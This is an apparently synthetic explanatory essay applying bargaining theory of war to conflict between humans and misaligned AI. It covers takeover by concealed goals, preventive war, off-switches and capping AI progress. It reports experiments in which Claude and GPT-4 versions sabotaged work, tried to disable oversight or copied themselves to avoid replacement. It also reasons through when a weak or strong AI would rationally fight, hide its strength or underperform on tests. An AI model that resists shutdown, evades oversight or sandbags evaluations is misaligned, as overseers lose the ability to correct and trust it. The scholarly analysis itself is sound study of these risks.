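# The balance of power between humans and AI, and whether it leads to war or to one-sided disempowerment

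## What power, war and disempowerment mean here

The balance of power between humans and AI is the relative strength of the two sides if AI systems came to pursue goals that conflict with human ones. The subject belongs both to AI safety, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, and to the study of war, including the long-standing question of why some rivals fight and others settle. Most of the writing concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The question is whether a conflict with them would resemble a war between states, or whether humanity would lose control of its future with little or no fighting.

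### Misaligned goals and why they could lead to conflict

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most paid work better than people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" for AI with roughly human intelligence and "artificial superintelligence" for AI that is more intelligent than humans.

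An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that people did not intend or do not want. Salib and Goldstein use "goal" to mean that a system's actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others, which does not require consciousness. Misalignment arises because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing goals into them, and a system can learn something else. In one case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course of a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same balloons instead of finishing the race. Misalignment is possible even with a well-chosen reward. Another AI, trained to gather apples in a world full of monsters, also learned to collect protective shields, and it kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

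Misalignment is not a threat by itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system which put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A serious conflict requires a system that cares far too little about what happens to people, or cares so much about something else that what happens to them hardly matters to it.

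The usual argument for expecting serious conflict is that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. One intermediate goal is staying switched on, since this helps a system achieve whatever final goal it has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals. So does keeping the final goals intact, because if someone rewrites a system's goals, it will stop working towards the old ones. The reason to pursue these intermediate goals is strongest when the final goal is open-ended. Another factory always helps a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, but a power station is of little use to one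 that wants a single coffee in the next five minutes.

Thorstad separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last claim supports the fear of disempowerment, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people and the law. An AI might have similar scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence because, as Thorstad concedes in the same paper, a system that did want to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal its plan.

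Tarsney tests how well the idea holds up when stated formally. Nobody knows what a future AI will want, so Tarsney chooses an agent's utility function (a score for each possible outcome) at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and asks whether an agent maximising that score would more likely than not seek power. Tarsney finds that it would, in several senses of "power". But we can't rank many pairs of options by power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases we can't use the result to predict what it would choose. The result is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This matters for the balance of power because it suggests that the motive to seize control is linked to the ability to do so.

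Experiments have not settled the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the evidence covers systems released up to mid-2025, which are already out of date. Researchers may never be able to collect some of the missing evidence, because a responsible laboratory cannot release a dangerous system to see what it does.

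### Power as the chance of prevailing

If the conflict of goals is real and serious, what each side can do about it depends on its power. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes its definition of power from the bargaining model, a standard theory that treats war as the destructive alternative to a deal. A side's power is its chance of winning if the two fight, written *p*. If AI's *p* is 0.3, humans have a 0.7 chance of winning, on the simplifying assumption that one side always wins.

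This definition is narrow and leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word. It is also distinct from intelligence. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no way to act on the world. They call the range of actions open to an agent its affordances. An AI on a sealed computer can act only through the people who operate it. With an internet connection, the same AI can do far more. Bengio and colleagues note that even the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. The connection therefore raises the AI's *p* without making it more intelligent.

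Resources matter only for what they can do to a particular opponent. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems, so a state could hold an enormous stockpile without shifting the odds. Writers on instrumental convergence tend to use "power" differently, to mean an agent's general ability to get what it wants. An AI that doubled its computing capacity would be more powerful in that sense, but *p* would not change if human defences had improved by as much.

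Humans currently hold all legal authority. Salib and Goldstein explain that under existing law an AI system is property and has no rights, so its owner may copy, alter or delete it at will, with the backing of police and courts. But an owner who has the right to switch a system off must still find every copy and reach the machines to do it. Law affects *p* indirectly, because it gives millions of people a shared expectation about whose side to take.

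An AI might be likely to win a fight (a high *p*) and still lose most of what it wanted from winning. Rough parity therefore requires that each side has a real chance of winning and can inflict serious losses on the other.

The phrase "each side" is a simplification. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another, much as theorists of war treat each state as a single player. Goldstein allows the AI side to be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies or a union of quite different systems. Humans may also be divided. Two hostile groups of people could each align an AI to their own interests, and the AIs would then be in conflict even though neither was misaligned.

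With those cautions, Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three ranges:

- Low-power AI is AI that humans can reliably control, however sharply its goals conflict with theirs. The example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could turn off instantly.
- Moderate-power AI has capabilities at roughly human level, with wide margins in both directions. It has some chance of escaping human control, and it runs a real risk if it tries an all-out fight.
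- High-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

The ranges run from *p* near 0 to *p* near 1, though Salib and Goldstein set no thresholds. They study only the middle range because they are interested in what law can do. They consider weak systems little cause for concern, and they think little can be done about very powerful ones. A moderately powerful AI faces a difficult choice about how to deal with people, and different legal rules might change its decision. Salib and Goldstein separately expect such systems to dominate in the short and medium term. If AI instead passes through the middle range quickly, their analysis covers only a small part of the danger.

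The top boundary is also blurry. Salib and Goldstein say that even a superintelligent AI might not count as high-power, because human labour could remain worth buying long after AI does every job better. That gives an AI a reason to avoid a fight, but it doesn't improve humans' chance of winning one. An AI could be certain of winning and still prefer to trade. So it helps to distinguish *p* from leverage, meaning what humans can withhold from an AI plus the losses they can impose on it.

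### Four different outcomes

Goldstein defines war broadly, as large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of some goal. The definition should also require that both sides can fight, since otherwise killing people who cannot resist would count as war. For example, it would be a war if AI systems waged a guerrilla campaign inside a weak state and the government fought back.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. It can happen without anyone dying or any AI seeking it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction, and might instead leave humanity completely and permanently marginalised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control can occur when AI systems actively undermine human control or when people passively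 cede it. For example, governments and companies might hand over one decision after another, each afraid of falling behind its rivals, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to check or take back, leaving people alive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer deciding anything important.

Takeover is disempowerment that AI systems bring about by seeking control. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that behaves well while it is weaker than its overseers, hides its goals, and tries to take control only once it expects to succeed. They compare this strategy to a well-planned coup.

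Extinction is the death of all humans. It could follow a takeover, as in the common example of an AI that gains control and converts all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. It could also happen without a takeover, if a war released something that killed everybody and left the AI systems without the human labour they needed to keep running.

War and disempowerment can each happen without the other. Humans could win a war with AI and keep control, or an AI could take over by persuasion and fraud without any fighting. Yet people often give a single probability that covers all these outcomes. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, about a 19 percent chance that a failure to control future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That figure doesn't distinguish war from a quiet takeover, or outcomes in which humans survive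 from those in which they don't.

### The thesis to test

The thesis is that humans and AI systems will fight a war only if their power is roughly equal, meaning each has a real chance of winning and can badly hurt the other. If AI is much stronger, the more likely failure is one-sided, with humanity losing control or dying out without a real fight.

Goldstein writes that strategic models of conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. People do not bargain with ants or go to war with them. He makes the remark in passing to explain why his paper leaves out far stronger AI, and he does not defend it at length.

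Bengio and colleagues write, "Negotiation relies on a balance of power". Their example is two countries with nuclear weapons, where peace is stable as long as each knows that attacking could bring about its own destruction. That protection disappears if one country finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty, and they expect superintelligent AI to be in that position towards humans. Goldstein treats parity as the condition for war, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as the condition for a deal, but the two views are compatible because being able to do real damage makes a side both able to fight and worth bargaining with.

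Both claims still need to be examined, and both are open to doubt. If war meant only violence between sides that can both act, the first part of the thesis would be nearly true by definition. But a side can be able to act without having a real chance of winning. Goldstein himself describes poorly coordinated AI systems that could disrupt a human government, and guerrillas can do that for years with no prospect of defeating it. If that counts as war, then war does not require parity. Bengio and colleagues give an example that raises a problem for their own claim. They say a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it depends on the prey for its own survival. There is no balance of power between the two. The prey lasts because it is useful to the predator, so the behaviour of a far stronger side must depend on what it needs as well as on what it could do.

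## Why comparable strength makes war possible

War destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would do better to agree on the likely outcome beforehand. Conflicting goals and a chance of victory for each side are therefore not enough to explain a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a theory of war has to explain what stops two sides from finding a deal that both prefer. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI. The model is hard to reconcile with the idea that war depends on parity, because in the model two equal sides have just as much reason to settle as two unequal ones.

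### The bargaining range

Fearon gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each person $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and neither will accept less. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range.

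Goldstein's version replaces the $20 fee with damage to the prize. Sides A and B dispute a pot of resources that counts as 1. If they fight, A wins with chance *p*, war destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A accepts any share of at least *p*(1 − *d*), and B accepts any division that leaves A at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is really the least that B will take for itself.)

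| A's chance of winning (*p*) | Share that war destroys (*d*) | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.98901 | 0.99001 |

The last two columns always differ by *d*, because the terms containing *p* cancel when you subtract one limit from the other. If war would destroy the same amount in both cases, two equal sides have as much room for a deal as a strong side and a weak one, so parity alone doesn't cause war. The value of *p* determines where the range lies, and therefore who gets most of the pot.

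The bottom row of the table is closest to the case of a far stronger AI. If A is the AI and B is humanity, peace is still possible, but it leaves humanity with about 1 percent of the pot. That settlement might be disempowerment, depending on whether humans could still decide anything important with what they kept. The AI would also have little reason to negotiate, since even the best available deal would save it only a thousandth of the pot.

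The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild for states. The first is that there is a true value of *p*, even if neither side knows it. The second is that neither side prefers a 50 percent chance of the whole pot to a certain half. The third is that the sides can divide the pot as finely as they like.

Fearon doubts that many state leaders have been keen gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an AI could be one. Suppose it cares so much about complete control that it values a share *x* of the resources in dispute at only *x* squared, so half is worth a quarter as much to it as the whole. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the resources, this AI will hold out for about 64 percent, while humans with ordinary preferences will concede at most 55 percent. The two sides will fight even though they agree on the odds and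 would both keep their word. But the AI goals in the usual examples don't create this preference for gambling. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible can make twice as many with twice the resources, so it values resources in proportion to their amount, and there are still deals that both sides prefer to war.

Some things are also hard to divide, such as whether an AI is running or switched off. Fearon replies that rivals can usually add payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns, and he mentions Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are still deals that both sides prefer to war. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that the difficulty is one of trust, because two sides could toss a coin for the prize but the loser might not honour the result.

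### Disagreement about who would win

If a deal exists, the sides go to war only when something prevents them from reaching it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One is that a side can't trust the other to keep the deal, a problem that is especially serious when the balance of power is changing. The other is that each side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide it.

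In the $100 example, suppose both people are certain they would win. Each then values a fight at $80, and $100 can't be split so that both get $80. Smaller disagreements can also rule out a deal. In Goldstein's version, the bargaining range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, this gap must be more than 0.25. For example, if A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 0.4, A will demand at least 0.56 of the pot and B will concede at most 0.52.

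Russia and Japan had a disagreement of this kind before their war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates add up to well over 100 percent. Japan had the better information. Its intelligence service knew where Russia was weak in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew much better than the Russians how much their army had improved over the previous decade. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had too. But the tsar made no real concessions, because he didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

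Japan could not easily correct the mistake. Revealing military strengths helps the enemy prepare for them, and merely claiming to be strong is unconvincing because a weak state would claim the same. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing because a bluffing state would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

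Baliga and Sjöström show that whether bargaining can prevent war depends on what the sides are hiding. If both know the balance of power and hide only how much they would mind fighting, a mediator can keep the peace by dividing what is in dispute in proportion to strength, at least when neither side gains by striking first. If they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will settle only for a large share, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless large demands carry some risk of war.

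Bargaining can also fail when neither side has any secrets. A side gains an advantage by committing itself first, for instance by occupying disputed land so publicly that it can't retreat. The other side must then accept this or fight. If both commit themselves at once, neither can back down. In the 1750s, Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims to it. Their forces clashed, and the two countries ended up in a war that neither government wanted, according to a historian whom Baliga and Sjöström quote. An AI that copied itself onto thousands of machines to strengthen its position could end up in the same kind of conflict with a government that had publicly promised to delete it.

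Goldstein expects strength to be unusually hard to judge in a conflict between humans and AI. Researchers measure AI capabilities largely with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might take unfamiliar forms, such as a struggle for control of large parts of the internet. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, whereas rival states have often fought over the same land before. Developers don't write an AI's strategies and have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. A system that is predictable in testing may do something surprising elsewhere. AI systems also make decisions far faster than people, and it is hard to say how much that would help them.

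All this makes *p* hard to estimate, but it doesn't show that the two sides would disagree about it. Humans and AI might be equally unsure and settle on the same odds. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AI systems may analyse evidence in ways that people don't. Both sides may bluff, which works better when the truth is hard to check. People may also be overconfident. Many doubt that AI will ever be more than an obedient tool, and anyone who believes it will only ever be a tool will put humanity's chance of winning at 1 and see nobody to bargain with.

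Overconfidence seems the most worrying of these. Different methods of analysis would matter only if somebody was reasoning imperfectly, because under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information reach the same estimate. Imperfect reasoning may well occur, but it could become less common as AI systems improve. In 1904 the Russians were the stronger side and were overconfident, and information could be unequal in the same way between humans and AI. An AI trained on what people have written about their armies, power grids and past wars might estimate human strength quite well, while humans had little more than test results from which to estimate the AI's.

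Goldstein's remedies include better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. Testing would help less if an AI could deliberately underperform, because a poor result might not mean the AI was weak.

### Whether parity makes a deal harder to reach

Disagreement about *p* can occur at any level of power, so it doesn't yet explain why equal sides would be more likely to fight. The winner is hardest to predict when the sides are nearly equal, but they can still agree on the odds, just as two people can agree that a coin is fair. A better argument is that nearly equal sides are more likely to misjudge their relative strength. The political scientist William Reed argued in 2003 that states know least about their relative strength near parity, and that this makes parity particularly dangerous.

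The same mistake about strength can do more harm when the sides are evenly matched. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and that B thinks A is half as strong as it really is. If the sides are actually equal, A's chance is 0.5 but B puts it at 0.33, a difference of 0.17. If A is actually 100 times stronger, its chance is 0.99 and B puts it at 0.98, a difference of 0.01. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a difference of more than 0.11 rules out a deal, so the mistake leads to war only when the sides are equal.

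But this assumes that war is equally destructive in both cases, whereas Goldstein expects it to be less destructive as the gap in power grows. If war between the unequal sides would destroy only a thousandth of the pot, a difference of about 0.001 is enough to rule out a deal, and B's mistake is ten times that size. A less destructive war leaves a narrower bargaining range, which is easier to miss, so talks are no less likely to fail. The stronger side just has less reason to care if they do.

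Whether costs really fall also depends on whose costs Goldstein means. His *d* combines the damage to both sides, whereas Fearon gives each side its own cost. A person who kicks over an ant-hill does the ants great harm and suffers almost none. The stronger side's costs also depend on what the weaker side can destroy, which may have little to do with the weaker side's chance of winning. A few people with access to the data centres that an AI runs on might do it enormous damage even with almost no hope of defeating it.

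The most promising argument for the thesis is that seizing something leads to war only if the owner resists, and a weak owner may not. In Fearon's model, where each side has its own cost of fighting, B would rather fight than lose everything only if its chance of winning is greater than its cost as a share of what is at stake. If A has a 0.95 chance of winning and B's cost is a tenth of the stakes, B's 0.05 chance of winning is less than its cost of 0.1. B then does better to hand everything over, and A can take it all without a war.

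Fearon measures a side's losses from war relative to the value of what is at stake, so the more a side has at stake, the weaker it must be before it gives in. People who expect to die anyway lose little more by fighting, so they might resist even with almost no chance of success. A far stronger AI that wanted to avoid resistance would have to leave people something to lose, or keep them from realising what was happening.

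### A weak AI with nothing to lose

An AI could be in the same desperate position, which is the main counterexample to the claim that war needs parity. Suppose an AI owns nothing and expects its developer to shut it down. Its share of the pot if nothing changes, which Goldstein writes as *q*, is zero. It will prefer war if *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than *q*. If its chance of winning (*p*) is 5 percent and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot (*d*), war is worth 0.04 to the AI, so it prefers war. A 1 percent chance would also be enough. AI systems have no legal rights, so a misaligned one could easily be in this position.

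Even then, war can be avoided. As the top row of the table shows, the AI and its human opponents would both do better with any deal that gave the AI between 0.04 and 0.24 of the pot. But if people put the AI's chance of winning at zero, they won't expect it to fight and will offer it nothing. A deal also requires the AI to believe that people would keep their side of it, which is hard when its owner can delete it at any time.

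An attack of this kind might not amount to a war. The AI loses 19 times out of 20, and if it loses within an hour, the result is a failed revolt. An AI with some control over the timing might also wait for better odds. But a system that could hide copies of itself and keep attacking for months could start a real war, even though it would almost certainly lose. Attacking makes sense to the AI because it has nothing now, so even a small chance of winning is better than not fighting.

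### The mismatch between power and benefits

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) develops the same comparison into a general result. In his model, two states bargain over territory. One holds a share *q* and the other holds the rest. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it or attack. Both know *p*, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war.

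A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share. Since fighting harms both states and they agree on the odds of winning, at most one of them can be dissatisfied. If the satisfied state knew how much the other would accept, it would offer just enough to prevent a war. But it doesn't know. A generous offer is safer but may give away more than necessary, so the satisfied state often accepts some risk of war in return for a better deal.

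Powell works through a case in which each state's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the dissatisfied state holds nothing and has a 0.8 chance of winning, and war would cost the satisfied state 0.5. The satisfied state's best offer is 0.55. War is worth more than that to the dissatisfied state if its own cost is below 0.25, so there is a 25 percent chance that it will attack.

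Averaged over all the possible costs, the chance of war is

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as *p* and *q* differ by no more than a half. Beyond that it stays at one quarter. If a state's power matches the share it already holds, the chance of war is zero, whether the territory is split 50–50 or 90–10. If a state holds half the territory but has a 0.9 chance of winning, the chance of war is 24 percent. The ceiling of one quarter comes from the assumption about costs, and a different assumption would change it. The absence of war when *p* equals *q* is a sturdier result, which holds for any beliefs about costs as long as neither state is a keen gambler.

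For an AI that holds nothing, the mismatch is *p*. The formula gives a chance of war just under 5 percent when *p* is 0.05 and 25 percent at parity. This partly supports the thesis, since war is much more likely at parity than when the AI is weak. But beyond parity the chance stays at 25 percent, even when the AI is overwhelmingly strong.

That conflict with the thesis may be smaller than it looks, because "war" in Powell's model means only that one side attacks, and an attack with a 0.99 chance of success could be the kind of one-sided takeover that the thesis predicts. The model also assumes that a state's likely costs stay the same as it becomes more powerful. Powell notes that if they fell instead, war would still not occur when *p* equals *q*, but the chance of war when they differ would depend on details that he leaves open.

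If the result carries over to AI, people could reduce the risk of war by giving AI systems a stake in the existing order that roughly matches their power. That stake would be small while AI is weak. But if an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war, people would have to give up about 99 percent of what the two sides would be fighting over, so avoiding war would do them little good.

### What wars between states show

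Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether equality or inequality keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists favour equality. As the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains, no world government exists to restrain a dominant country, so they think other countries have to be strong enough to do it. The opposing school thinks a clear inequality, or preponderance, is safer. It includes A. F. K. Organski, who founded power-transition theory, which predicts war when a rising challenger catches up with the dominant state. Organski argued that a much stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. His argument is very close to the thesis about AI, and in both cases the peace might be bad for the weaker side.

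Powell explains why neither school is obviously right. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but its opponent also demands more. The first effect makes war less likely and the second makes it more likely, and each school emphasises a different one.

Early statistical studies disagreed about whether war is less likely when states are equally powerful or when one is much stronger. Powell lists one study that found equality safer and others that found preponderance safer. Another found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth, and others found no significant relation. He suggests that the studies may have disagreed because they generally didn't account for what each state already had. In his model, two equally powerful states should be at peace if they have equal shares, but might well fight if their shares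 are very unequal. A study that counts both pairs as equal could therefore find almost any relation between equality and war.

*Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reports that many independent studies of pairs of states suggest a link between parity and war, but that researchers have found no consistent relationship at the level of the whole international system.

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to see which of seven features, including roughly equal power, went with the outbreak of war. The evidence generally supported the expected links when he examined the features individually. When he analysed them together, being neighbours was the most important feature of war-prone pairs, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of an overwhelming preponderance of power ranked fifth,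 ahead only of the presence of a major power. Bremer concluded that researchers' priorities might be seriously distorted.

Bremer found that very unequal pairs of states fought less, even after he accounted for other features, but several other factors mattered more. His finding does not establish a link between war and parity, because one state can be clearly stronger than the other without being overwhelmingly stronger.

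Equal states may also need a reason to fight. In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), Lemke and Werner argue that war becomes significantly more likely when a challenger reaches parity with a dominant state, and also when the challenger's military build-up is extraordinary and exceeds the dominant state's. They treat such a build-up as a sign that the challenger is determined to change the existing order. They apply this argument to local rivalries as well as to the most powerful states. Their argument fits well with Powell's model, in which power leads to war only when a state is dissatisfied with what it has.

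Studies of this kind often count the same pair of states again every year, but whether two states are at peace this year depends partly on whether they were at peace last year. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, re-examined Bremer's results with newer data and with this problem in mind. The paper's subtitle is "Democracies May Not Be that Peaceful after All". If the link between democracy and peace is open to doubt, it would be unwise to rely too heavily on preponderance, which Bremer ranked lower.

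Even perfect statistics would be hard to apply to AI. Researchers usually measure a state's power by adding up things like its soldiers, military spending, steel production, energy use and population. An AI could be dangerous without a population or steel production. It is also unclear what being neighbours would mean, because an AI's data centres might be inside human cities, as Goldstein notes.

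A more serious limitation is that these studies only count wars. They classify two states as peaceful if they don't fight, whether they reached a fair agreement or the weaker one gave in to every demand. The data therefore offer some support for the claim that very unequal sides seldom go to war. But they don't measure what the stronger side does instead, which is the part of the thesis that matters most if AI becomes far stronger than humanity.

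The data also include no case like the AI that owns nothing and expects to be shut down, because every state in them already has territory and a government. A rebellion would be a closer comparison, but studies of pairs of states leave out civil wars. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and he suggests that humans and AI systems might come to resemble two ethnic groups in one country.

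The effects of parity are also hard to separate from those of a shifting balance of power. Two states often become equal because one is catching up with the other, so a war that breaks out near parity may have more to do with the catching up than with the equality. Powell's model can't separate the two because it holds *p* fixed. AI capabilities are improving quickly, so if humans and AI ever reached parity, the balance would probably still be shifting.

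## How a shift in power can lead either side to strike first

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the AI once it is stronger. If humans can't trust the AI to keep the agreement, the two sides face what Fearon calls a commitment problem, an idea that Powell developed in 2006. Unlike a disagreement over strength, a commitment problem doesn't require secrets or mistakes, so the two sides can end up fighting even if they agree completely about the odds of winning, now and in the future.

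### Why a declining side might attack

Suppose humans and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.2 chance next period. The winner of a war now would take both pots, but the war would destroy a fifth of each. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to humans.

If humans keep the peace, the most the AI can give them this period is the whole pot, worth 1. Next period a war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, so the AI will need to offer them only 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to humans, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

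War now is worth only 0.32 to the AI, and both sides would do better with a deal that the AI could not break. If the AI could bind itself to give humans 0.7 of each pot, humans would get 1.4 in total and the AI would get 0.6. But next period the AI would get 0.3 by keeping that promise and 0.84 by breaking it, and humans can work this out in advance.

The same calculation with other odds gives different results:

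| Humans' chance of winning now | Their chance next period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | Better choice for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.16 | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.40 | Keep the peace |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.16 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Keep the peace |

In the second row, humans expect to lose some power but still be strong enough next period to demand a decent share, so a large enough concession today can satisfy them. If their chance of winning is 0.8 now, they attack only if they expect it to fall below 0.35.

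A war next period would destroy 0.2 of the pot, and these figures assume that the AI keeps everything saved by avoiding it. If humans could secure more than 60 percent of that saving, they would get over 0.28 next period, and the motive to attack in the first row would disappear. But humans would have just lost most of their power, so they would be badly placed to demand that share.

An attack of this kind is a preventive war. As Salib and Goldstein explain, the declining side may attack only because it fears the concessions it will have to make later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. They and other writers call this situation a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. Goldstein mentions scholars who think Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming relatively stronger. He also lists the completion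 of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 among the sudden shifts in power that made war more likely. That shift may have been a second cause of Russia's war with Japan, along with the tsar's bad misjudgment of his opponent.

A rising side usually gains by waiting, but fear of a preventive attack can make it strike first. In the first row, the AI gets at least 0.84 from peace, even if it gives away the whole of today's pot. But if it expects humans to attack anyway, waiting won't bring peace. If surprise raised its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3, striking first would be worth 0.48 to it instead of 0.32.

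The table also shows that a declining side can have reason to attack before the two sides reach parity. Humans are most tempted to attack when they are still far ahead. In the last row, where the odds are even, they keep the peace although they expect to be powerless next period, but that result depends on how much of the future is at stake. If ten more pots followed instead of one, fighting at even odds would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4, while peace would still be worth at most 1.

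An early attack does not necessarily start a war. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Goldstein gives as an example of prevention, was a strike on a single site. A developer that deletes an AI system that can't resist also acts preventively without starting a war.

### Sudden gains, self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AI. First, developers can make AI more capable by using more data and computing power, and research on language models has found that performance improves at a fairly predictable rate as they do. Second, some abilities appear abruptly, so a larger model can do a task at which smaller ones failed completely. Third, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, which could make each advance speed up the next.

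Goldstein worries most about sudden gains in power. He cites Fearon's later argument that rational rivals may still be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that a fast shift leaves the declining side little time to find allies, strengthen itself or reach an understanding with its rival.

However, the evidence for sudden jumps comes from benchmarks, which are a poor guide to *p*. An AI that suddenly became good at arithmetic might be no more dangerous. But if an AI gained the ability to copy itself out of its developer's computers, power might shift a great deal in a day, even if the AI's average score barely changed.

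Some bargains would themselves shift power. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are high ground, so whoever holds them is better placed to win the next fight. Giving up part of such territory to settle one dispute makes the next one harder to win.

Goldstein thinks a dispute over an AI's freedom to improve itself would be of this kind. Suppose an AI offers people a cure for a disease in return for permission to become more capable. People get the cure, but they then face a stronger AI that can demand new terms. Allowing only a little self-improvement doesn't solve this, because it still shifts power a little.

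An off-switch creates the same problem for the AI. An AI that accepts one has to trust people not to use it, and people who promise to leave the AI running might later change their minds. Salib and Goldstein report two studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that other systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by introducing subtle mistakes into their work, trying to disable oversight or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers designed these situations to test for such behavior, so the results show that resistance is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

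Better oversight may make it harder for people and an AI to reach an agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that has nearly all the bargaining power and achieves less of its own goal whenever people correct it. The more likely people are to correct it, the more it has to care about them before it will accept correction. An off-switch that rarely worked would therefore be easier to agree on, but it would be of little use.

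### Halting AI progress or capping it

Humans can stop AI from becoming more capable, which is a milder option than war. In Mohseni's model, the two sides first reach an agreement while the AI is fairly weak. Humans can then halt the transition and keep those terms, or let it continue and bargain again. By then the AI may have more independence and more bargaining power, and a breakdown in talks may harm people more. Humans halt when they expect the new agreement to leave them worse off than the old one. If they would halt at given levels of these three factors, they would also halt at any higher levels at which the two sides could still agree.

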